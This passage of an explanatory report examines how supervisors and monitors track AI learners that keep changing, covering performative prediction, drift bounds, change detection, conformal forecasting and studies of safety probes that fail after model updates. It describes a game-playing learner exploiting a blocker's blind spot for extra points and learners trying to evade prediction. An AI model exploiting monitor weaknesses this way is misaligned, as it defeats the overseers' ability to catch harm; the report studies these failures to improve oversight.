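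Removing all limits on the avoider's calculation doesn't make the argument work. If the predictor has no limit either, the two may calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. The supervisor's capability relative to the learner's therefore still matters. The paradox poses little problem for a supervisor that has much more computing power than the learner and a forecast the learner can't see, but it may be a serious problem for one with less computing power if the learner is trying to avoid prediction.

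Supervisors often reveal their forecasts by acting on them. The agent can read what the guardrail predicts in SafePred's explanations, and it can infer some of this from a refusal alone. Intervention also makes forecasts hard to check. If the supervisor predicts that the agent will delete a backup and blocks a command to prevent it, no one can tell from the log whether the prediction was right.

### A public forecast that comes true

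The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, partly because people react to public forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a formal reply about price forecasts in 1954, and Herbert Simon published one the same year about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct.

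In the simplest version of the argument, p is the published forecast of how often something will happen, from 0 to 1, and r(p) is the true rate once people or machines have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is correct if r(p) = p. At p = 0 the true rate can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher. If r is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the two must therefore be equal for at least one p from 0 to 1.

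This argument doesn't apply to the lamp because its response to the forecast changes abruptly. Suppose the lamp switches on whenever the forecast probability of "on" is below 50 percent, and off otherwise. Raising the forecast from 49 to 50 percent then drops the actual probability from 100 percent to zero, so no forecast is correct.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can handle even jumps if they choose their forecasts partly at random. For the lamp, they could toss a coin to choose between announcing 49 and 51 percent. The lamp would then be on half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average. Perdomo also proves that forecasters can find such forecasts efficiently from data, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

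These forecasts are nearly useless for telling whether the lamp will be on. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. A supervisor needs forecasts that distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones, and forecasts that are right on average may not do this.

### When refitting settles

A correct forecast may exist without anyone knowing what it is. The obvious way to look for it is to make a forecast, see what happens, refit the model to the new data and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies when this works. It calls a prediction *performative* if it changes the data it is meant to predict. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting would not change it.

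Suppose the company predicts each month how often its agent will attempt a forbidden command, and sets the number of checks accordingly. The agent keeps learning from the checks, so the true rate depends on the forecast,

r(p) = a + b p.

The number b measures the agent's reaction to the forecast. It is negative if a higher forecast leads to fewer attempts, perhaps because the agent learns that forbidden commands fail, and positive if a higher forecast leads to more, perhaps because the extra refusals make the agent try other commands. A forecast p is correct when p = a + b p, so the correct forecast is p* = a/(1 − b), unless b is 1.

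If the company uses each month's true rate as the next month's forecast, then

p(next) − p* = b × (p − p*).

Each round of refitting multiplies the forecast's error by b. Unless the first forecast is already correct, the forecasts settle only if b is between −1 and 1. In all the invented cases below, the correct forecast is 20 percent and the company starts from 25 percent.

| a | b | Next four forecasts (percent) | Result |
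|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.5 | 17.5, 21.3, 19.4, 20.3 | Settles |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 22.5, 21.3, 20.6, 20.3 | Settles |
| 0.40 | −1 | 15, 25, 15, 25 | Alternates forever |
| 0.44 | −1.2 | 14, 27.2, 11.4, 30.4 | Swings further each time |
| −0.10 | 1.5 | 27.5, 31.3, 36.9, 45.3 | Runs away |

Even when refitting settles, it may do so slowly. With b at −0.9, it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth of its original size, or almost two years of monthly updates. This assumes that a and b stay the same throughout, but a learner can also change for reasons unrelated to its supervisor.

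The company can sometimes do better by reacting less. With b at −1.2, it could move its forecast only halfway to the new rate each time. The forecast then goes from 25 percent to 19.5 percent, then to 20.05 percent. Using older data has a similar effect, and *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves a better convergence bound for refitting that includes data from earlier rounds. Neither remedy works with b at 1.5, because moving towards the latest rate takes the forecast further from 20 percent. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) also finds that when the reaction is too strong, refitting in small steps can fail at any step size.

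The general theorem has the same form. Let ε measure how much the data change when the model changes, γ how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β how quickly the slope of that error changes with the model or the data. Refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

In the company's case, if error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition is again that b lies between −1 and 1. The theorem also requires the error to be strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped and nowhere flat). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. The errors of neural networks generally aren't strongly convex, so refitting a neural monitor may settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

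*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable forecast can also be the worst one available. In the linear case, for example, suppose the true rate is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the predicted chance that the agent breaks a rule on a given night. Refitting settles because b is 0.8, and the forecast it reaches is 50 percent. The average squared error of that forecast is 0.25, the highest of any forecast from 0 to 100 percent. A forecast of zero would lower the true rate to 10 percent and have an error of 0.10.

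A forecast of 100 percent would also have an error of 0.10, but the agent would then break the rule on 90 percent of nights. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two forecasts. When forecasts affect behaviour, a supervisor has to consider each forecast's effects as well as its accuracy.

### A blocker and a learner that kept changing

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a fixed monitor to oversee programs that were still learning to play three Atari video games. They declared one outcome in each game a catastrophe. In *Pong*, for instance, it was the program's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and in *Road Runner* it was the character dying on the first level. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *blocker*,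 to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours while the program continued training.

The blocker saw the current screen and the proposed action, so it didn't have to predict the learner's choices. In *Pong* and *Space Invaders* it prevented every catastrophe, whereas learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The *Pong* blocker also worked on learners with different designs, including one that had been rewarded for causing the catastrophe in earlier training.

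In *Road Runner*, the first blocker worked well early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight. The game gave extra points for a certain kind of death, and through trial and error the learner had reached a situation unlike the blocker's training examples, where the blocker failed to prevent that death. The learner could exploit this failure without any information about the blocker, just by repeating whatever earned points.

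The learner driving the model racing car also changed, but the safety filter's model of the car applied wherever the learner drove. The blocker had learned from examples of an inexperienced player's actions, so its accuracy depended on the learner's policy even though its input didn't include that policy.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training labels and trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The lower rate still means about 100 deaths per million frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to label more data as the learner's behaviour changes. But each new blocker changes what the learner learns next, and the later work on performative prediction shows that repeated rounds of retraining don't always converge.

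The experiment also tested whether the learner could do without a blocker once it had learned to avoid catastrophes. Some learners received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were never blocked, and they never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this seems to have happened because the learner forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30 percent. An estimate made when the probability was lowest could therefore have been too low by a factor of hundreds of millions later on. Attempts at catastrophic actions stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both further learning and random choices.

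A blocker also takes longer to train when the learner is careful. In *Pong*, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the learner became careful, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

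## How fast can a learner change before the supervisor's model fails?

A supervisor can refit its model whenever the learner changes, but collecting new data takes time, and the learner may change again before the supervisor has enough. How far the model falls behind depends on how fast the learner changes, how rare the behaviour being predicted is, and how much the supervisor learns from each observation.

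### How much history to use

Suppose a company estimates how often its agent does something risky by counting the risky episodes among the last n. Suppose also that the true rate changes by at most Δ from one episode to the next.

The episodes in the count are on average about n/2 episodes old. If the rate has been moving steadily in one direction, they make the estimate wrong by up to about nΔ/2. Chance adds a second error, because n episodes are only a sample. Its typical size (the standard error) is at most 1/(2√n). The total is therefore about

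nΔ/2 + 1/(2√n)

at worst. A longer history increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when

n = (2Δ)^(−2/3),

and the error is then (3/4)(2Δ)^(1/3). If Δ is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point per episode, the best window is 63 episodes. These are the errors in percentage points:

| Episodes counted | From old data | From chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 15.81 | 16.31 |
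| 63 | 3.15 | 6.30 | 9.45 |
| 250 | 12.50 | 3.16 | 15.66 |
| 1,000 | 50.00 | 1.58 | 51.58 |

A company that uses every record it has can do much worse than one that discards most of them. The error scales with the cube root of Δ, so to halve it, the agent must change eight times more slowly and the company must use a window four times as long. Even if Δ is one in a million, the error is almost one percentage point.

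These figures assume a rate near 50 percent, where chance error is largest. Chance error is smaller for rarer behaviour, but the estimate also has to be more precise. If the rate is about 1 percent and Δ is 0.00001, the rate could double in 1,000 episodes. The best window is then about 460 episodes, and the error is about 0.7 percentage points, which is most of the rate.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tested whether discarding old data improves a statistical check for model updates. The check should give a wrong range at most 5 percent of the time. When the data changed in sudden bursts, a version that kept all its data was wrong 15.6 percent of the time, while one that restarted every 2,000 data points was wrong 6.5 percent of the time. The remaining errors above the 5 percent limit came from bursts shorter than the 2,000-point window. A shorter window would follow these bursts more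 closely but would need more labelled data.

### Bounds from learning theory

A policy model has to predict different behaviour in different situations, which takes more data than estimating a single rate. Learning theorists measure the complexity of a family of yes-or-no rules by its *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of situations that the rules can label in every possible combination.

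Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, explain that learning from the last r examples leaves a sampling error of order √(d/r) and a drift error of order rΔ, where d measures the complexity of the model family and Δ is the most the whole distribution of examples can change per step. The best r gives an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that order in general. This is the same cube root as before, but it now includes d, so a family eight times as complex doubles the error. A detailed policy model is therefore harder to keep up to date than a crude one, though the crude one may miss important distinctions.

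Supervisors can do better if the learner is less noisy. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, assumed that at any moment the right answers follow some exact rule in the family, and that the rule changes slowly. A badly wrong model then soon makes an unmistakable error. They proved that a simple method, which picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on recent examples, can keep its error rate at ε as long as Δ is below a constant times

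ε² / (d ln(1/ε)).

For two common families of rules, they also proved that no method, however much computing power it has, can keep up if Δ is above a constant times ε²/d. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) report in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* that Long later removed the logarithm from the first bound. The error then grows with √(dΔ), so the learner only has to change four times more slowly to halve it. If d = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the square root gives an error of about 3 percent and the cube root gives 10 percent, ignoring constants.

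The cube root is probably the better guide to language-model agents, because they act partly at random and their policies may not match any rule in the supervisor's family. When Helmbold and Long dropped the assumption that the family contains the right rule, the drift their method could tolerate fell to order ε³, which again gives a cube root when solved for the error ε. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) also arrives at Δ^(1/3), for a case where noise corrupts some of the labels.

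More computing power doesn't help past these limits because the missing information isn't in the data yet. Helmbold and Long illustrate this with a truck that may or may not be spraying water as it drives down a dusty road. Every minute, somebody has to guess whether a random point on the road is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry, and checking one point behind it shows whether the truck is spraying. But the first guess about a point behind the truck is a coin toss. A learner with many habits that may each have changed is like many trucks on many roads, and the supervisor has to find out about each habit separately, with a first guess that may be wrong.

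The same bounds indicate how often a supervisor has to review the agent. If the company reviews only one episode in eight, the agent can change eight times as much between reviews, and the smallest possible error in the first example doubles to about 19 percentage points.

In practice the company doesn't know Δ. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that nobody can estimate the drift error from the data if each version of the distribution yields a single sample. Mazzetto and Upfal's method gets around this by comparing the last r examples with the last 2r, and it keeps doubling r until the two samples no longer agree closely enough. They proved that the result is almost as good as if the supervisor had known the drift in advance, up to a constant factor. The constant is large, because the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. Hanneke and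 colleagues solved the same problem for exact rules by using, roughly, the longest recent period that a single rule can explain with few mistakes.

Helmbold and Long's results, like those of Hanneke and colleagues, assume that the changes don't depend on which examples the supervisor sees. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to refusals breaks this assumption, so it may be harder to track than the bounds imply.

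### Noticing a sudden change

A vendor can replace an agent's language model overnight. The supervisor's model of the agent then becomes wrong all at once, and the supervisor needs to notice quickly.

A standard method called *CUSUM*, for "cumulative sum", keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Suppose the share of risky episodes jumps from 1 to 2 percent. A risky episode is twice as likely after the jump, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. A clean episode is slightly less likely, so it subtracts ln(0.99/0.98), or 0.010. The score never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. After the jump, it rises on average by

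I = 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015 ≈ 0.0039

per episode.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. If M is the average number of episodes between false alarms, a threshold of ln M is high enough, and the delay is roughly ln M / I. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no method has a shorter worst-case average delay when M is very large. With one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 9.21/0.0039, or about 2,350 episodes. The agent would do something risky in about 47 of them, instead of the usual 23 or 24.

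The formula overestimates the detection delay for a change this small, because a threshold of ln 10,000 would produce far fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 episodes. If a company lowered the threshold until it had one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, it could expect to notice the jump after roughly 700 episodes, by a standard approximation, which is still a long time if the agent is doing damage.

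Large changes take far fewer episodes to detect. By the same formula, a jump from 1 to 20 percent takes about 21 episodes, while a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent takes about 8,400. The supervisor also has to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. A score designed for a jump to 2 percent tends to fall if the true rate is below about 1.4 percent, so a small rise could go unnoticed for a very long time.

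The delay is also shorter if each observation is more informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to language models that start making things up in the middle of an answer. Its signal combines 33 measurements for each token, and a change in that signal provides an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, nearly 900 times as much as an episode in the example above. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay for any detector is about 1.3 tokens. This is a theoretical limit, not a measured result, and it relies on a simple statistical model of the measurements.

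### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so rare that a supervisor may never see one before it matters. By the 3/n rule used in the pausing example, the company needs about 30,000 failure-free episodes to be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 episodes.

If the vendor updates the agent every 5,000 episodes, no version completes 30,000. Completing 5,000 without a failure rules out only failure rates above about six in 10,000. An agent that fails twice in 10,000 episodes, double the acceptable rate, would still have a 37 percent chance of doing so. More careful analysis can't fix this, because the evidence it would need about that version doesn't exist.

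The company could add up the records of successive versions, but it would have to assume something about the updates. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues accept in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that an old system's history can inform the assessment of its replacement, but note that this is harder for software than for purely mechanical systems.

How far an old record helps depends on how sure the company is that the update did no harm. Suppose it is 90 percent sure, and that a harmless update means an agent that never fails. The other 10 percent is the chance of an agent that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 episodes. Such an agent would get through 5,000 episodes cleanly about 61 percent of the time. After a clean record of that length, the company's confidence is

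0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.61) ≈ 94 percent,

which is still short of 95, even with the generous assumption that a good version never fails.

A similar problem arises when developers find a failure during testing, fix it and start counting successes again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing, even though starting again discards the earlier successes. For a language model, even this assumption may be too optimistic, because an update can change behaviour unrelated to the fault it was meant to correct.

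The figure of 30,000 also assumes that the episodes are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines this assumption for a nuclear power plant's safety system and concludes that it can make assessments extremely optimistic. If an agent repeated 300 tasks 100 times each in nearly the same way, its 30,000 episodes may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, which would exclude only failure rates above 1 percent.

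### A guardrail with an old chain

A *stale model* is one that the supervisor fitted to an earlier version of the learner. Even a small change in the learner can make the model's forecasts wrong in a way that is hard to see.

In the Markov chain from the discussion of guardrails, an agent in the "risky" state, where deletion protection is off, returned to "working" with probability 0.6 and stayed in "risky" with probability 0.3. Suppose an update makes the agent slower to turn the protection back on, so that it returns with probability 0.3 and stays with probability 0.6. The chance of harm at each risky step is still 0.1, and the transition probabilities from "working" are the same as before.

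With w and r again standing for the chances of finishing without harm from "working" and "risky", the equations are now

w = 0.2 + 0.7w + 0.1r,

r = 0.3w + 0.6r.

The second gives r = 0.75w, and then w = 0.89 and r = 0.67. The stale chain still gives 0.93 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, a guardrail using the correct chain would intervene at the start of every run, while one using the stale chain would intervene only once the agent is in "risky". With a threshold of 0.75, the correct chain would trigger an intervention in "risky" and the stale chain would never trigger one.

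Without a guardrail, the share of runs that end in harm rises from 6.7 to 11.1 percent. Each risky step still leads to harm 10 percent of the time, but the agent now takes an average of 2.5 such steps per visit instead of 1.4. An engineer who checked only the rate of harm per risky step would see no change from last month.

The supervisor can detect the change much sooner from the agent's moves between states than from harmful outcomes alone. If it counts only harmful outcomes, the formula ln M / I, with M at 10,000, gives a delay of about 690 runs. If it records every move out of "risky", it needs about 44 such moves, which the agent makes in about 40 runs. However, this requires someone to keep recording while the agent is in use, and Wang and colleagues did not do this for ProbGuard.

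### Forecasts that correct themselves

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduces a method that adjusts forecasts after every mistake, without requiring a model of how the learner changes.

Suppose the supervisor forecasts an upper limit on how much data the agent will delete each night, and wants the agent to exceed the limit on one night in ten. This target is α = 0.1. The supervisor sets the limit from past nights, at the level that the agent exceeded on a share α_t of them. After each night it updates that share by

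α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the agent exceeded the limit and 0 if it did not, and η is a small step size. With η = 0.005, every miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which raises the next limit. Every success raises α_t by 0.0005, which lowers the limit slightly. One miss cancels nine successes, so the process balances when one night in ten is a miss.

The value of α_t can't drift away for ever. If it falls below zero, the method sets an infinite limit, which the agent can't exceed, so α_t has to rise again. If it goes above one, every night counts as a miss and it has to fall. From this, Gibbs and Candès prove that after T nights the share of misses differs from α by at most

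(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT).

With the numbers above and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 nights the share of misses could still be as high as 28 percent, but after 10,000 nights it is within 1.8 percentage points of the target.

The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so it holds even for one that changes every night or reacts to the forecasts. Gibbs and Candès tried the method on stock prices, whose daily movements change greatly in size during a crisis. For four stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, the share of correct forecasts over two-year periods stayed close to the target of 90 percent, while a fixed method's share strayed far from it. They chose those four out of 12 because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

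With a larger η, the forecasts adapt faster but are less steady. A 2022 sequel, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, proves bounds that cover shorter periods and don't require knowing how large the changes are.

### Why a correct average doesn't make each night safe

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) describes a forecaster that achieves perfect average coverage without learning anything. Most of the time it predicts that anything may happen, and the rest of the time it makes a prediction that can't come true. On the servers, it could set no limit on nine nights out of ten and an impossible limit on the tenth. Its forecasts would be worthless, even though it would miss exactly 10 percent of the time.

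An honest forecaster can also make its mistakes at the worst times. If the disk is full on 100 nights out of 1,000, the forecasts could be wrong on all 100 and right on the other 900, which would exactly meet the target. To prevent an irreversible loss, such as that of the last backup, the company needs the forecast to be right on the night when the agent is about to delete it.

A very strict guarantee about the average can even make individual forecasts worse, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Suppose the agent never changes, and every forecast has exactly a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Over a million nights, the number of misses would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300 by chance. The bound of 181/T allows a difference of only 181, however long the process runs. To stay within it, the method has to set limits too high after bad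 luck and too low after good luck.

Gui and colleagues show that a method can meet the guarantee and still be about as accurate from night to night as an ordinary method that assumes nothing ever changes, as long as the guarantee doesn't require the error in the average to shrink faster than 1/√T. A stricter guarantee necessarily makes individual forecasts less accurate.

If the agent changes, we can't say anything about individual nights without assuming something about the changes. Liang and colleagues assume that the observations are independent and that the distribution of forecast errors moves by Δ per step on average. Their method restarts when it detects an unusual run of misses. On an average night, the actual chance of a miss then differs from the intended chance by order Δ^(1/3), ignoring logarithms and an error that fades with time. They prove that no method of the same kind can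 do better, so the cube root from the start of this section applies to these forecasts too.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) builds the method into a safety filter for simulated vehicles. The filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe each proposed action is, and requires a larger safety margin when recent estimates have been too high. This led to fewer safety violations than a fixed margin, especially in situations unlike the training data. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft rather than hard. It limits the long-run share of bad actions, as measured by the network's own estimate of safety, and the backup controller may itself be unsafe.

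All of this requires the supervisor to find out whether each forecast was right, and a late answer delays the corrections. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles a delay of τ steps by running τ separate sequences of corrections in turn. Each sequence gets only one update every τ steps, so the same argument gives a bound τ times as large. If an audit takes 20 nights, the company needs 20 times as many nights for the same assurance.

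### The data-rate theorem

Control theory has an exact result for the minimum information needed to control an unstable system. Suppose a machine's distance from its target triples at every step unless a controller corrects it, and the controller's estimate places that distance within a 1-metre range. One step later, the range has grown to 3 metres. A sensor that sends one bit per step can identify which half of the range the machine is in, which narrows it to 1.5 metres. The uncertainty therefore grows by half at every step, and eventually the controller can no longer keep the machine near its target. With two bits per step, the sensor can identify the right quarter, and the uncertainty shrinks from 1 metre to 0.75 metres.

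A sensor that sends R bits per step divides the uncertainty by 2^R, so R must average more than log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains the *data-rate theorem*, which extends this to linear systems that are unstable in several directions. The critical rate is then the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in those directions, and no controller can keep the system stable below it. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that nothing else about the system affects this rate.

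This might apply to oversight, because supervisors often receive very little information. If 1 percent of an agent's episodes are risky, a report of "risky" or "clean" carries at most 0.08 bits on average, so it takes at least 12 reports to provide one bit. If the result does apply, a supervisor who gets nothing else could not control an agent whose deviation from its intended behaviour doubled every episode.

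But the theorem sets a minimum information rate only for changes that compound. If the agent's rate of risky behaviour moves by at most Δ per episode, as in the window calculation, the uncertainty grows by a fixed amount each episode instead of by a fixed factor. Any steady supply of information, however small, can then keep the uncertainty bounded, although the bound may be too loose to be useful. The theorem is more relevant to a learner whose changes compound, such as one that trains on its own output. Even then, nobody has a formula for the growth factor of a language model's policy.

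The theorem also assumes that the controller knows how the system behaves and can push it in any direction needed. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) relaxes the first assumption, giving a strategy that uses a limited number of bits to control a system that grows by an unpredictable factor at each step. Nonlinear systems are harder. *Invariance Properties* points out that holding such a system at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting position are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods work for all three in linear systems.

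Stability in this sense only means that the error doesn't grow without limit. A machine that always stays within 10 metres of its target is stable, but it can still hit a wall 2 metres from the target.

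## What happens to monitors when AI models and agents change?

How well a supervisor can track a changing learner depends on how fast the learner changes, which for real AI systems can only be found by measurement. In 2026, several researchers tested how well monitors cope when a language model changes. Much of this work concerns *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe might flag a harmful request before the model starts to respond. Probes take little compute to run, but each one is trained on a particular version of a model, and developers often update the model without retraining the probe.

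### Frozen probes on updated models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe was trained either to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations or personal data, or to distinguish requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that sound dangerous. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again. Testing five copies of each probe across several layers and updates gave 2,520 combinations.

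The score was the *AUC*, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

*Quantization* stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, and with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

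| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8 to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast makes sense because engineers design quantization to leave a model's outputs almost unchanged, while fine-tuning is meant to change the model. But the 2,520 combinations are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the fine-tuning figures come from four training runs on each of two models, with each run tested through many probes and layers.

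The results also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57 percent of tests on the personal-data probes showed a large drop, compared with 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for refusals. A third of these tests involved quantization, which caused only 16 large drops in total, so the rate for the personal-data probes after fine-tuning alone must have been at least 82 percent.

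One of the fine-tuning runs trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may have altered the activations that these probes read. Yet fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

### A signal that moves

For 42 of the combinations, Duan trained new probes on the updated model, and these probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. The information was still in the model, but no longer where the old probes read it.

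Suppose a model has just two activations, a and b. Harmful prompts give a = 1 and b = 0, and harmless ones give a = −1 and b = 0, so a probe that reads a separates them perfectly. Fine-tuning then rotates the activations by 90 degrees. Harmful prompts now give a = 0 and b = 1, and harmless ones give a = 0 and b = −1. The old probe now outputs zero for every prompt, although a new probe that reads b would make no mistakes.

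This suggests a repair that takes little work, called *label-free realignment*. The supervisor runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In the example, prompts that used to have a = 1 now have b = 1, so the map turns b back into a. The supervisor then runs the old probe on the mapped activations. The supervisor doesn't have to label which prompts are harmful, because fitting the map only requires matching each prompt's new activations to its old ones.

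Duan tried this on 216 combinations, of which 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard for success was low, requiring a probe only to recover half of its lost AUC or get above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The personal-data probes, for instance, had an AUC of 0.855 before the update and between 0.853 and 0.861 after the repair. Fitting the map to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair relies on a real correspondence between the two models. Realignment also requires activations from both versions, which a company that rents a model through a vendor's interface usually can't get.

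Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail on the updated model before testing them. The predictions used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the arrangement of the old model's activations. For a type of update missing from the training data, the predicted and actual drops in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of average drops. For an unfamiliar model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, though the study included only two models, which left little data to learn from.

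Such predictions are good enough for deciding which probes to test first, but Duan warns against using them in place of a test. They come from a limited change model, which predicts an update's effect on the monitor but not on the AI model's behaviour.

### When the threshold is wrong

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor in use also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUC stays the same, but harmless prompts that used to score just below the threshold now set off the alarm.

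Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested guardrail probes on 16 real updates to public models, in 18 comparisons. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then switched to the updated model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent when Mistral-7B changed from a basic text predictor into a version that follows instructions. The AUC fell by only 0.006. A later update to the instruction-following version instead reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, though its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria, so those criteria can miss failures that matter a great deal in practice.

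The false-alarm rate is easy to correct. The supervisor keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the new model and moves the threshold until the probe flags 1 percent of them again. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average rate came back to within 2 percent of its target. But moving the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. In the case with the most false alarms, the probe caught 39.6 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 percent after the correction.

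Realignment alone often left the threshold wrong. The false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. A supervisor who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

### Simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. They then simulated drift by adding noise to the embeddings, without updating any model. At a noise level of 0.02, the classifiers' AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

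The classifiers' average confidence fell much less, from 85 to 73 percent, and 72 percent of the wrong verdicts had confidence above 80 percent. A supervisor who watched only confidence might not notice that a classifier had stopped working.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a shift of about one degree, but it seems to be much larger. Their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the roughly 900 numbers in an embedding whose total length is 1. The combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √900 = 0.6, which turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may cause a different kind of drift. The fall in AUC was also about nine times the median that Duan measured after LoRA fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confidence is a poor warning sign than that ordinary updates destroy classifiers.

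Some probes keep working after large changes to the model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will solve a task correctly. A probe trained on Apertus-8B at step 400,000 of the model's initial training still had an AUC of 0.74 on the final version, more than two million steps later. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship transferred between basic and finished models with little loss when they read the activations at the text itself. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, which may be one reason they did worse.

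### Probes that move between models

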